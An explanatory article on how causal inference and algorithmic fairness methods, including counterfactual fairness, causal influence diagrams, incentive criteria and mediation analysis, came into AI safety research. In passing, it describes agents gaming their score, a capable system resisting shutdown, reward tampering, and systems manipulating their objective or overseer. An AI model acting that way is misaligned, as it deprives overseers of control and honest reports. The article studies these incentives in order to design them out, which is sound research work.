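# How causal inference and fairness researchers enter AI safety research

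## What do the two fields study, and what counts as moving into safety research?

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that studies what would happen if something were changed, which often differs from what correlations suggest. Algorithmic fairness studies whether automated decisions about loans, bail or job applications treat people justly. It is part of AI ethics, which covers the justice, accountability and social effects of AI systems, mostly those already in use. AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from AI, especially from advanced systems. It looks at how to make these systems pursue what people intend and how people can keep control of them. Since the late 2010s, ideas and some researchers have moved from causal inference and fairness into AI safety.

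### Seeing, doing and asking what would have been

A lawn and a sprinkler are enough to show what causal inference adds to ordinary statistics. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, imagines a sprinkler that is on half the time and grass that is healthy half the time, with these joint probabilities:

| | Grass unhealthy | Grass healthy |
|---|---|---|
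| Sprinkler off | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Sprinkler on | 0.05 | 0.45 |

If someone sees healthy grass, the chance that the sprinkler is on is 0.45 out of 0.50, or 0.9. If a gardener instead lays healthy turf by hand, the chance is still 0.5, because grass doesn't affect sprinklers. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed this style of causal model, writes the probability after seeing healthy grass as P(S=1 | H=1) and the probability after laying it as P(S=1 | do(H=1)). The table is the same in both cases, but working out the second probability also requires knowing which way the causation runs, which the table doesn't show.

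Setting a variable by hand is an *intervention*. To calculate its effects, researchers use a *structural causal model*, which is a set of variables, each with an equation that computes it from its direct causes and chance. On Carey's lawn, a coin toss decides whether the sprinkler is on. Whether the grass thrives depends on the sprinkler and the type of grass. Nine lawns in ten thrive only with water, and one in ten thrives only when dry. To intervene on a variable, the researcher replaces its equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged.

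A *counterfactual* is a question about what would have happened in the same case had a variable been set differently. For example, if the grass is healthy, would it have been healthy with the sprinkler off? To answer, the researcher first uses what happened to update the probabilities of the chance factors. Healthy grass is either the ordinary type, watered (probability 0.9), or the dry-loving type, unwatered (0.1). Second, the researcher intervenes by setting the sprinkler to "off", and third, runs the equations again. The ordinary grass now fails and the dry-loving grass survives, so the probability that the grass would have been healthy is 0.1.

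Experiments cannot always settle a counterfactual question, which matters for all later work that borrows from this method. Carey describes a second lawn with three types of grass: one that is always healthy, one that needs water and one that never grows. If these types have probabilities of 10, 80 and 10 per cent, every observation and experiment comes out the same on both lawns: 90 per cent healthy with the sprinkler on, 10 per cent with it off. (Carey prints 5, 90 and 5, which does not quite reproduce the first lawn.) An owner therefore cannot find out by experiment which lawn is theirs. But given healthy grass, the chance that it is the always-healthy type is 0.10 out of 0.50, so the counterfactual answer is 0.2 on the second lawn, compared with 0.1 on the first. Pearl therefore ranks seeing lowest, doing above it and counterfactuals highest, since each level requires knowledge that the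 one below cannot supply.

### From equal rates to counterfactual fairness

The early definitions of fairness in machine learning stayed at the bottom of that hierarchy. The simplest is *demographic parity*: the predictions should have the same distribution in every group. If Ŷ is the prediction and A the protected attribute, such as race or gender, then

$$P(\hat{Y} \mid A=0) = P(\hat{Y} \mid A=1).$$

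A lender satisfies demographic parity by approving the same share of applicants from each group. Much of the standard's appeal is that anyone with a list of decisions and group memberships can check it. But an employer can also meet it by hiring at equal rates from two groups while choosing carefully from one and at random from the other, which sets up the second group's hires to do worse.

Other statistical criteria address this by using the true outcome. *Equality of opportunity* requires the lender to approve the same share of people in each group among those who would repay. These criteria can conflict with one another. When groups differ in their average outcomes and the predictor makes mistakes, it cannot have both equal error rates and equally trustworthy predictions across groups. Worse, the recorded outcome may itself reflect injustice. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and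 colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a city that forecasts crime from arrest records. Because of segregated housing, residents of one race live in neighbourhoods with more police, who make more arrests. An algorithm that equalises its error rates using those records treats arrests as if they were crimes, so the unfairness remains.

Where a disparity came from is a causal question, and Kusner and colleagues answered with a causal definition, the first explicitly causal approach to fairness by their own account, though they note that another group had independently brought causal models to the subject. A decision is *counterfactually fair* to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. In symbols, let a subscript on Ŷ mark the value to which an intervention sets the protected attribute. The predictor is counterfactually fair if, for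 a person with attributes x and protected attribute a,

$$P(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a) = P(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a)$$

for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ that the protected attribute could take. Both sides start from the same person as that person actually is, which is what the part after the bar means. The left side gives the prediction with the actual attribute. The right side gives it after an intervention that sets the attribute to a′ and lets everything downstream of it change too, while the background factors that nobody observes stay put. The three steps from the lawn do the computing.

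Kusner and colleagues use the example of a red car to show that an algorithm can be unfair even if nobody tells it the applicant's race, contrary to a common idea of fairness. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. Members of a certain race like red cars too, for reasons unrelated to their driving. An insurer who charges more for red cars therefore overcharges them, even if race is deleted from the data. Adding race can remove the overcharge. If the preference for red is the sum of a part due to race and a part due to aggression, a regression that includes both colour and race can subtract the first part, leaving aggression, which is what the insurer wanted to know. In general, Kusner and colleagues recommend building the predictor only from factors that the protected attribute does not influence.

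All of this depends on having the right causal model. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) explains that one must first decide which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes one of them close to the actual world. The formula assumes an answer to questions such as what the life of "the same" applicant would look like with a different race.

Researchers have also disputed whether causal methods add anything. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that any counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial change makes any algorithm with demographic parity counterfactually fair. They also tested three simple benchmark methods against three existing algorithms for counterfactual fairness and reported that two of the simple methods beat all three algorithms on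 fairness, accuracy and efficiency on several data sets. Ricardo Silva, who co-wrote the 2017 definition, replied in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that counterfactual fairness implies parity only in the simplest causal models, and that parity does not imply counterfactual fairness even in those models.

Silva's counterexample is another case of the lawn problem. Suppose a lender has one test score for each applicant, with a bell-shaped distribution in each group, and standardises it by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The standardised scores have the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds. Now take an applicant one standard deviation above her group's mean, whose standardised score is 1. The score she would have had in the other group depends on the correlation, ρ, between a person's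 score in one group and the score the same person would have had in the other. If ρ is 1, she would score 1 again, and the lender has treated her fairly. If ρ is 0, her score in one group doesn't help predict her score in the other, and her expected score there is 0. Nobody can be observed in both groups, so ρ can't be estimated from data. Parity therefore implies counterfactual fairness only if we assume that ρ is 1. The counterexample disproves the theorem but doesn't affect the benchmark results, and a simple method may still do well on those data sets.

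Silva acknowledges that the assumption is untestable, quoting the 2017 paper's warning that structural equations are "in general unfalsifiable even if interventional data for all variables is available". The definition keeps this weakness when researchers use it in another field. Carey, who uses counterfactuals to define safety properties, concedes that questions comparing two incompatible worlds have drawn the same criticism and that the thesis could not always leave them out.

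### A field with a home conference and a field without one

Fairness research has its own conference, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), which first met on 23 and 24 February 2018 at New York University's law school. It grew out of a workshop on fairness in machine learning that had run for more than four years, along with smaller ones on recommender systems, language processing and data transparency. According to an ACM FAccT press release from January 2018, the organisers wanted to bring that technical community together with lawyers, social scientists and policymakers. The conference was originally called FAT\*. Benthall's *Critical reflections on FAT\* 2018* explains that the asterisk was a programmer's wildcard, meaning that the scope was wider than any one of the workshops. The conference joined the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) in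 2019 and took its present name after the 2020 meeting.

The first FAccT programme had 17 peer-reviewed papers, and the two that won prizes show the range of the work. One worked out the mathematical trade-off between fairness and accuracy in classification. The other was a case study of a risk-prediction tool that child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used to screen calls to a maltreatment hotline. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) describes the conference as "the central venue" for the area. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), which compares the literatures of AI ethics and AI safety, reports that the conference had published 937 papers by July 2025. It finds that ethics papers have long dealt with injustice and tangible harms, while safety papers mostly try to anticipate risks from what AI systems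 may become able to do. Both literatures are concerned with transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

On the safety side, Carey's thesis focuses on the problem of controlling AI systems. Designers struggle to specify a goal that matches exactly what they mean. In one well-known case, an agent trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game kept collecting power-ups instead of finishing the course. A far more capable system with a slightly wrong goal might benefit from ignoring or preventing an instruction to shut down, since it cannot pursue its goal when it is off. Carey studies such cases with causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs that mark some variables as an agent's decisions and others as the utility it maximises. Carey also notes that some experts consider this concern about control unrealistic, or a distraction from making AI fair and interpretable.

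AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh could take their ethics papers from the proceedings of FAccT and its sister conference on AI, ethics and society, but for safety they had to combine 383 papers from an earlier review with 1,397 more, mostly from the websites of laboratories, institutes and individual researchers. They left out blog posts, although they acknowledge that much of the newest safety work first appears as preprints or on forums such as LessWrong. Their figures for safety therefore depend on which websites they chose. Without a conference like FAccT, newcomers to safety also have no obvious point of entry, and their move into the field is less visible because their first work on a topic such as shutdown may appear on a personal web page.

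### Four outcomes

AI safety research has no formal point of entry, so "moving into safety research" can mean several things. This section distinguishes four outcomes that a list of publications would lump together.

1. The tool moves and the person does not. Safety researchers pick up a method, and its inventors carry on with what they were doing.
2. The person changes job or agenda. Someone who worked on causal inference or fairness now works on alignment, control or another problem that the safety field regards as its own.
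3. The person brings the old question to new systems under the name of safety. Someone who examined hiring software for discrimination now examines a language model for discrimination, and the employer, the funder or the author calls the result a safety evaluation.
4. The person declines. Someone with the relevant skills considers the safety agenda and turns it down for stated reasons.

Strictly, only a change of job or agenda counts as a conversion. Carey's thesis is a clear case of a tool moving into safety research without such a change. It cites counterfactual fairness as a precedent for specifying how a controllable AI system ought to behave, but none of the four people who wrote the 2017 paper is among the collaborators Carey thanks. The initiative came from the safety side. Carey had already published on shutdown in 2018, and recalls discussing in 2019 with Tom Everitt, a co-author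 on much of the later work, whether Pearl's models might apply to problems in AI safety.

The hardest case to classify is a researcher who applies an old question to new systems, because the label can change while the work stays the same. Whether this counts as entering the field depends on how broadly "safety" is defined. The test is what the researcher now tries to find out, regardless of job title or affiliation. Researchers count as declining to enter the field only if they have said so and explained why, since a fairness researcher who has never written about AI safety may be busy, uninterested or unaware of it.

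## How does a causal diagram show what an agent has an incentive to do?

Causal influence diagrams, which Carey uses to study shutdown, grew out of the influence diagrams that Ronald Howard and James Matheson described in 1984. Analysts drew those to help people make better choices. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) instead assume that training leads a machine-learning system to whatever choice scores best, and use the diagram to predict what that choice will depend on and what it will influence. They can do this without looking inside the system, and even before it is built.

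The approach dates from 2019, when Tom Everitt of DeepMind and several co-authors wrote three papers on it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gave the general method. Another paper redrew existing frameworks for safe advanced AI as diagrams, and the third examined reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that measures its success. The 2019 definitions of incentives wrongly included outcomes that the agent had no means of bringing about. By those definitions, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even though none of its moves can do that. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) set out to repair this flaw in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*. The 2021 paper combines the 2019 and 2020 definitions, and the Causal Incentives Working Group, whose members include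 Everitt and Carey, lists both earlier papers as superseded by it.

### The parts of a diagram

The 2021 paper's main safety example is a system that chooses which posts to show a user and maximises clicks. Its designers want posts that suit the user's interests. They don't want the system to polarise the user so that the user clicks more predictably. The diagram has five variables, joined like this:

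- original opinions → model of opinions → posts
- original opinions → influenced opinions → clicks
- posts → influenced opinions
- posts → clicks

The posts are a *decision node*, a variable the agent chooses. The clicks are a *utility node*, a quantity the agent maximises, and no arrow leaves them. The other three variables are *structure nodes*, which the agent neither chooses nor maximises. An arrow normally means that one variable directly affects another, but an arrow that ends at a decision is an *information link*, which marks something the agent can observe when it decides. This system observes its model of the user's opinions but not the opinions themselves.

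A *policy* is a rule, possibly with some randomness, that turns what the agent observes into a decision. It supplies the equation for the decision, the only variable that lacks one. Once the agent adopts a policy, the diagram and its equations form an ordinary structural causal model, so the usual interventions and counterfactuals apply. An *optimal policy* is any policy that reaches the highest possible expected utility. There may be several, so two of the four incentive concepts below concern what all the optimal policies have in common.

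Everitt and colleagues consider only diagrams with a single decision. These can represent a predictor that learns from labelled examples and, if we treat the choice of its whole policy as the decision, an agent that acts many times.

### What an agent gains from knowing something

Carey explains the *value of information* with a guessing game. A player earns 1 for naming the side on which a fair coin has landed and 0 for a wrong guess. A blind guess is worth 0.5 on average, while a player who sees the coin first is sure of 1. The value of information of the coin is the difference, 0.5. In general, let V\* be the highest expected utility that any policy can reach. A variable X has value of information for a decision D if

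$$V^*(\text{with a link } X \to D) > V^*(\text{without it}).$$

The question makes sense only for variables that the decision does not affect, because a link from an effect of the decision back to the decision would create a loop.

The arrows alone are often enough to show that a variable has no value of information. The 2019 paper uses the example of a fitness app that recommends how many calories to eat. The user's physical activity affects both fitness, which the app maximises, and the step count on a tracker. The app also estimates walking distance from the step count alone. The step count is useful because it carries information about activity, but the distance estimate adds nothing once the app has the step count. Activity itself has value of information, because the app would give better advice if it could observe activity directly.

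The general rule behind these judgements is *d-separation*. Information flows along a chain of causes, and between two effects of a common cause, unless the variable in the middle is already known, which closes the path. A path through a common effect is instead closed until somebody observes that effect or something downstream of it. For example, if either a burglar or an earthquake can set off an alarm, learning of an earthquake doesn't ordinarily change the probability that there is a burglar, but once the alarm is ringing, it makes a burglar less likely. Two variables are d-separated if every path between them is closed, and then neither carries any information about the other.

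The graphical criterion for value of information starts by adding an information link from X to the decision. X can then have value of information if and only if an open path joins X to a utility node downstream of the decision, given the decision and everything else the agent observes. In the fitness app, the only path from the distance estimate to fitness runs through the step count. The app observes the step count, so that path is closed. The path from the step count back to activity and on to fitness is open.

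An observation that fails this test is *nonrequisite*. At least one optimal policy ignores all such observations, so an analyst can delete their information links without lowering the best attainable score. Two of the other criteria rely on the trimmed diagram, called the *minimal reduction*, because the full diagram can contain paths through links that the agent has no reason to use.

Everitt and colleagues prove that their criteria are *sound* and *complete*. A criterion is sound if, whenever it excludes an incentive for a diagram, no decision problem with that diagram has the incentive. It is complete if it excludes the incentive whenever the arrows alone are enough to rule it out. If a complete criterion does not exclude an incentive, some equations and probabilities that fit the arrows produce it, though the actual system may not follow them, so they say that the diagram "admits" the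 incentive.

For value of information, completeness was harder to prove than soundness. An open path means X and the utility can be statistically dependent, but it doesn't follow that knowing X would lead to a better decision. An attempted proof from 1999 overlooked this. Everitt and colleagues completed the proof by constructing, for every diagram that passes the test, a decision problem in which the agent does worse without X.

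### What an agent gains from controlling something

*Value of control* is what an agent gains from being able to set a variable. In the coin game, a player who can't see the coin but may place it by hand is sure of 1, so control of the coin is also worth 0.5. X has value of control if the agent could reach a higher expected utility by choosing X's equation as well as its own policy. A diagram admits value of control for X if and only if its minimal reduction has a directed path (one that follows the arrows forwards) from X to a utility node. In the fitness app, activity meets this condition. So does the tracker's firmware, since better firmware would make the step count more accurate. The distance estimate does not, because its only path to fitness used the link that the trimming removed.

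Value of control is a poor guide to behaviour, since it includes variables that the agent can't touch. The recommender would gain from control over the user's original opinions, but no arrow leads from its decision to them. The *instrumental control incentive* therefore covers only influence that the agent has and gains from. Its definition uses a counterfactual inside a counterfactual. Let d be some alternative decision, and let X_d be the value that X would have taken had the agent chosen d. Write U_{X_d} for the utility that results when X takes that value while everything else proceeds from the agent's actual decision. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π\*, there is a situation pa that the agent might observe and an alternative d such that

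$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid pa] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid pa].$$

In a post for a general audience, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain instrumental control incentives by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if the first copy affects the utility.

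Some invented numbers show how this works for the recommender. Suppose that its model correctly identifies a user as moderate. Users click a moderate post with probability 0.5, whatever their opinions. A polarising post makes a moderate user polarised with probability 0.4. Polarised users click it with probability 0.9, and others with probability 0.4. The polarising post therefore earns 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.60, which beats 0.50, so the optimal policy is to show it. To test for the incentive, keep the polarising post on the screen but hold the user's opinion at the value it would have had after the moderate post:

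| Post the user sees | Opinion the user holds | Chance of a click |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | As after the moderate post | 0.50 |
| Polarising | As after the polarising post | 0.60 |
| Polarising | As after the moderate post | 0.40 |

The score falls from 0.60 to 0.40, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the influenced opinion. If the polarising post could not change the user's opinion, it would score 0.10 lower than the moderate one. It actually scores higher because its effect on opinion adds 0.20. Researchers who study mediation, which means splitting an effect by the route it takes, would call this 0.20 difference a *natural indirect effect*.

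A causal diagram permits an incentive to control X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. If no such path exists, either the decision can't change X or X can't change the utility, so replacing X with X_d, the value it would have had after decision d, doesn't change the utility. If there is a path, suppose the decision is 0 or 1 and every later variable on the path copies the one before it. The utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal choice is 1. If X instead took the value it would have had after a choice of 0, the utility would drop to 0.

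A path in the diagram means the incentive is possible, but whether it exists depends on the numbers. If polarised users clicked the polarising post with probability 0.5 instead of 0.9, that post would score 0.44, less than the moderate post. The incentive would disappear, although the diagram would be the same.

Since the incentive depends on the whole path, a designer can remove it by cutting the path in one place. Posts will always affect opinions to some extent, so Everitt and colleagues change the objective instead. The system is rewarded for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, rather than for real clicks. With the invented numbers, the polarising post now scores 0.40 for a moderate user and the moderate post scores 0.50, so the system shows the moderate post. Later work generalised this kind of redesign under the name *path-specific objectives*.

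The redesign can fail if the prediction model learned from users whose opinions earlier posts had already shifted. Its predictions would then include the effect that the designers meant to leave out, and the system could choose the polarising post again. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if it were offered on its own. Carey and colleagues warn more generally in the 2020 paper that removing an incentive on one variable makes little practical difference if another variable acts as its proxy, because an incentive on the proxy can lead to the same behaviour.

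The 2019 paper applies similar reasoning to a system that answers questions and earns a reward when its answers prove true. If people read the answers, the answers can change events. A respected system that predicts a company's bankruptcy may cause it by frightening off investors. Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, proposed a remedy called the *counterfactual oracle*. For each question, the operators flip a weighted coin. On heads, they read the answer and always give a reward of zero. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and a machine later sets the reward by comparing the answer with what happened. The diagram has no arrow from the state of the world to the reward on heads, and none from the answer to the state of the world on tails, so the system can never earn anything by making its own prediction come true.

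### What a decision responds to

The 2021 paper's fairness example is a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The university wants accurate predictions, but it doesn't want the model to treat applicants differently because of gender or race. The diagram assumes that race affects which high school a student attends, and that the school affects the quality of the student's education and so the grade. Gender is assumed to affect none of these:

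- race → high school → education → grade → accuracy
- high school → predicted grade → accuracy
- gender → predicted grade

The predicted grade is the decision, accuracy is the utility, and the model sees only gender and high school.

A policy *responds* to a variable X if intervening to set X to some value x would change the decision for some setting ε of the background chance factors, so that D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε). X has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it. A diagram admits a response incentive on X if and only if its minimal reduction has a directed path from X to the decision.

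The first step in applying the criterion is to trim the information links. This removes the link from gender, which carries no information about the grade, and keeps the link from high school, which carries some. In the trimmed diagram, a path still runs from race through high school to the predicted grade, but no path runs there from gender. The diagram therefore admits a response incentive on race but not on gender. The table applies all four criteria to the trimmed diagram.

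| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | no | possible | possible | no |
| High school | possible | possible | possible | no |
| Education | possible | no | possible | no |
| Grade | possible | no | possible | no |
| Gender | no | no | no | no |

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem that connects response incentives to counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues defined in 2017. In a model with one decision, every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair with respect to a sensitive attribute if and only if that attribute has a response incentive. Kusner and colleagues had shown that a decision can be counterfactually unfair only if the attribute lies upstream of it. Race and gender both lie upstream of the predicted grade, so the prediction could be unfair on either ground. The new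 theorem shows which unfairness the objective rewards, and here that can only be unfairness about race.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that students are split equally between two schools, with average grades of 70 and 60. The predictor that minimises squared error gives 70 to everyone from the first school and 60 to everyone from the second. Consider an applicant from the second school who would have attended the first if her race had been different. The predictor gives her 60, but would then have given her 70. A predictor that gave everyone 65 would treat her fairly, but its mean squared error would be higher by 25. Training to reduce error therefore pushes towards the unfair predictor, even though race is not one of the model's inputs.

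Everitt and colleagues recommend taking away the model's access to the high school, which removes the response incentive. In this diagram, that leaves only gender, which doesn't help predict grades, so the best remaining predictor gives everyone the same grade. Race now has value of information, because it would be the model's best indicator of the school. If the university later added an input that correlated with race, the model would have an incentive to use it. The theorem has a limited converse. Without a response incentive, at least one optimal policy is counterfactually fair, but training might produce one that isn't.

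In *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, slides for a conference tutorial, Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023) distinguish auditing a trained model from auditing a training procedure. To audit a trained model, the auditor chooses a fairness measure and computes it. To audit a training procedure, the auditor asks whether every optimal predictor would violate the measure, which can be done before any model is trained. The auditor can ask the same question about other definitions of fairness.

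Carey and colleagues note in the 2020 paper that critics think counterfactual fairness classes too many decisions as unfair. If race affects a decision only through something that is reasonable to use, such as a driver's address in a forecast of accidents, some would call the decision fair. The 2019 paper instead tested whether the system has an incentive to work out the sensitive attribute. This is the same concept as the value of information, under an earlier name.

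Everitt and colleagues illustrated that test with graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where men had a higher admission rate than women because women applied to more competitive departments. In the 2019 paper, they imagined two universities that both decide by department, so gender affects admission by the same route in each. One only wants to fill each department with the right number of students. The other uses department as a stand-in for gender so that it can admit fewer women. Only the second university benefits from inferring an applicant's gender.

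The grade predictor passes the 2019 test, because race has no value of information when the high school already provides everything useful, but it fails the 2021 test, because race can have a response incentive. The 2020 paper suggested calling a decision problem unfair only if it fails both tests, so the grade predictor would not count as unfair. The 2021 paper relies on response incentives instead, because they match counterfactual fairness more closely. Which test is better depends on whether the wrong lies in what a system infers about people or in how their race changes what happens to them, and the diagram can't settle that.

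### How fair labels can lead to unfair predictions

Counterfactual fairness concerns how a predictor treats people. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a predictor is more unfair than the labels it learned from. Co-author Silvia Chiappa had already worked on causal definitions of fairness. The paper's measure starts from the *average total variation* (ATV), which is the marginalised group's average value of some variable minus the baseline group's.

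The *introduced total variation* is the size of the gap in the predictions Ŷ minus the size of the gap in the true labels Y:

$$ITV = |ATV(\hat{Y})| - |ATV(Y)|.$$

If it is positive, the predictor has introduced unfairness. If it is negative, the predictor has reduced the gap.

Their first example is a model that predicts from job applicants' degrees whether they will pass a hiring test. Among men, 80 per cent studied maths and 20 per cent statistics, and among women the shares are reversed. Mathematicians pass with probability 0.51 and statisticians with probability 0.49, so the pass rate is 0.506 for men and 0.494 for women, a gap of 0.012. If the model must answer yes or no and is scored by how often it is right, its best strategy is to predict a pass for every mathematician and a fail for every statistician. It then predicts a pass for 80 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women, a gap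 of 0.6. The model has introduced 0.588 of that gap, a quantity called the introduced total variation.

The graphical condition for unfairness includes the test for useful observations. A diagram allows cases where every optimal predictor introduces unfairness if and only if some feature is both requisite, meaning it can help with the prediction, and d-connected to the sensitive attribute. In the hiring example, the degree helps with the prediction and depends on gender. Real features often meet both conditions, so such cases are possible in many settings.

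The hiring model would not have widened the gap if it had reported probabilities. Under squared error, the best predictor gives mathematicians 0.51 and statisticians 0.49, and the gap stays at 0.012. When the best prediction under an error measure is the expected label, as it is here, introduced unfairness also requires that the model cannot see the sensitive attribute and could predict better if it did. In the terms used above, the attribute must admit value of information.

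A music course shows how this can happen even when the labels are fair. Equal numbers of women and men have high and low aptitude, and both groups pass the final test at the same rate. A model predicts the final result from a biased initial test. All high-aptitude men pass the initial test, but only 90 per cent of high-aptitude women do, and 5 per cent of low-aptitude students of either gender pass. Gender and aptitude both affect the initial result, so it is a common effect, like the alarm. Among students with the same initial result, gender therefore carries information about aptitude. A model without gender as an input makes the same prediction for everyone who failed, although some of the women who failed have high aptitude. Its average prediction for women is 0.04 lower than for men, even though the labels show no gap between the groups.

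Giving the model each student's gender closes that gap completely, just as adding race corrected the overcharge for red cars in the 2017 paper on counterfactual fairness. Ashurst and colleagues prove that this works for any relationship among the variables, as long as the labels, the measure of error and the optimal predictor are as described. Predictions for women who failed the initial test rise from about 0.10 to 0.14, but predictions for women who passed fall slightly, from 0.905 to 0.903. If the school rounds the predictions to a yes or no, the problem from the hiring example can return.

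Meeting the graphical condition makes introduced unfairness possible but doesn't show how common it is. Ashurst and colleagues drew 1,000 random six-variable models that met each condition. Introduced total variation was above 0.01 in 20 per cent of models with yes-or-no predictions, and in 16 per cent with the better-behaved measures of error. Random models aren't a sample of real lending or hiring systems, so these figures mainly show that the effect is neither rare nor inevitable.

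The measure can also miss unfairness because it compares only group averages. Suppose that human reviewers rate maths and statistics degrees equally, at 5 points, but add a point for men and subtract one for women. A model given only the degree, with the same shares of men and women as before, learns to score mathematicians at 5.6 and statisticians at 4.4. The gap between men and women shrinks from 2 points to 0.72, so the model appears to have reduced unfairness even though it now marks down statistics because more women study it. To detect this, Ashurst and colleagues also compare labels and predictions along a single route through the diagram, here the one from gender through degree.

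### Why one criterion serves fairness and safety

The response incentive applies to both fairness and control, because both concern whether a decision changes when somebody changes one variable. A fair system should ignore an applicant's race, so a response incentive on race is a cause for concern. A controllable system should stop when its operators tell it to, so a response incentive on a shutdown button may be desirable. Everitt and colleagues make this comparison in the 2021 paper. Because the mathematics is the same in both cases, people have to judge which variables should matter.

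The criterion is more useful for race than for the button. For race, the designer wants there to be no incentive, and if the minimal reduction has no path from race to the decision, soundness guarantees that some optimal policy ignores race, whatever the equations are. The designer does want an incentive to respond to the button, but a path shows only that one is possible. Whether an optimal agent responds depends on how the objective weighs stopping against carrying on, which the arrows don't show. Even a response incentive wouldn't be enough, since an agent that sped up its work when the button was pressed would also be responding to it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in their post that the graphical analysis can only distinguish responding from not responding, and they leave open how to work out whether an agent would respond appropriately.

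A recommender that changes a user's opinions to get clicks has the same structure as a problem that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who writes on AI risk, fears in far more capable systems. He has suggested that an advanced system would try to manipulate its objective, or the person overseeing it, to obtain more reward. In a causal diagram, either possibility is a path from the system's decision, through the objective or the overseer, to its reward. A designer can look for that path with the same criterion that identifies the user's opinions as something the recommender has an incentive to control.

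## How did methods built to find discrimination come to be used on agents and inside language models?

In the recommender example, the polarising post won because it changed the user's opinion, and that change alone was worth 0.20. *Mediation analysis* splits an effect in this way, by the route it takes. James Robins and Sander Greenland defined direct and indirect effects in terms of counterfactuals in 1992, and Pearl developed those definitions in 2001. In one of Pearl's examples, a drug gives some patients a headache, and the aspirin they take for it also affects the disease. The drug therefore acts on the disease both directly and through the aspirin.

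These definitions are older than research on algorithmic fairness. Fairness researchers adopted them to specify which influences of race or gender on a decision are wrong. In AI safety, some researchers use them to train agents not to benefit from a forbidden causal path, and others use them to find the parts of a language model that carry an effect.

### Direct, indirect and path-specific effects

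At Berkeley in the 1970s, gender could have affected admission directly, if departments treated men and women differently, or indirectly, through the department an applicant chose. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) recounts that the admissions gap between men and women disappeared when analysts compared applicants within departments, which suggests the effect was indirect.

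Both routes matter in a hypothetical university with two departments. The easy department admits 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, and the hard one admits 20 per cent of each. Three-quarters of men apply to the easy department and three-quarters of women to the hard one, so the university admits 50 per cent of men and 25 per cent of women overall. To split this 25-point gap, we calculate what share of applicants would get in if the departments treated them as women but they chose departments as men do. This is 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 20, or 35 per cent. The table also gives the opposite combination, in which the departments treat applicants as men but they choose departments as women do.

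| Departments treat applicants as | Applicants choose departments as | Admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Men | Men | 50% |
| Women | Men | 35% |
| Men | Women | 30% |
| Women | Women | 25% |

Let Y be admission, M the choice of department, a the value "woman" and a′ the baseline value "man". Y(a, M(a′)) is the outcome when gender acts directly as a, while the department is the one the applicant would have chosen under a′. Then

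$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}[Y(a, M(a'))] - \mathbb{E}[Y(a')]$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}[Y(a)] - \mathbb{E}[Y(a, M(a'))]$$

The direct effect is 35 − 50, or −15 points, and the indirect effect is 25 − 35, or −10 points. Together they make up the whole gap.

No real applicant is in the situation the second row of the table describes, so estimating that row from records requires assumptions. The main one is that nothing unrecorded affects both the choice of department and admission. If strong candidates prefer the hard department and are also admitted more often, but the records don't show who is strong, the split will be wrong.

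With several intermediate variables, there are more than two routes. A *path-specific effect* is the effect along a chosen set of those routes. Every variable behaves as if the attribute were a along the chosen routes and still a′ along the others. Direct and indirect effects are the simplest cases.

### Sorting routes into fair and unfair

*Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) defines discrimination as an effect of a sensitive attribute along causal paths that society disallows. It supports this definition with a 1996 US federal court ruling, which asked whether an employer would have done the same had the employee been of another race "and everything else had been the same". That question is about the direct effect of race on the employer's decision. Which other paths count as discrimination depends on the job. For example, a fitness test that fewer women pass may be a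 proper basis for hiring builders but not accountants.

Nabi and Shpitser also invented a case to show why comparing rates isn't enough. A state forbids employers to discriminate by past convictions. In a group that is half men and half women, 99 per cent of the men and 1 per cent of the women have a conviction. Employers hire 6 per cent of men with a conviction and 20 per cent of men without one. For women the figures are 1 and 5 per cent. The raw hiring rates are 5.95 per cent for people with a conviction and 5.15 per cent for those without. These rates hide the discrimination because almost everyone with a conviction is a man, and employers prefer men. If convictions were assigned at random, the rates would be 3.5 and 12.5 per cent.

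Their remedy is to find the probability distribution closest to the real data that keeps the disallowed effect at zero or within chosen limits. They call this distribution a "fair world" and make predictions from it. When the data can't determine the disallowed effect, they would rather have no method than a makeshift correction that leaves the discrimination in place.

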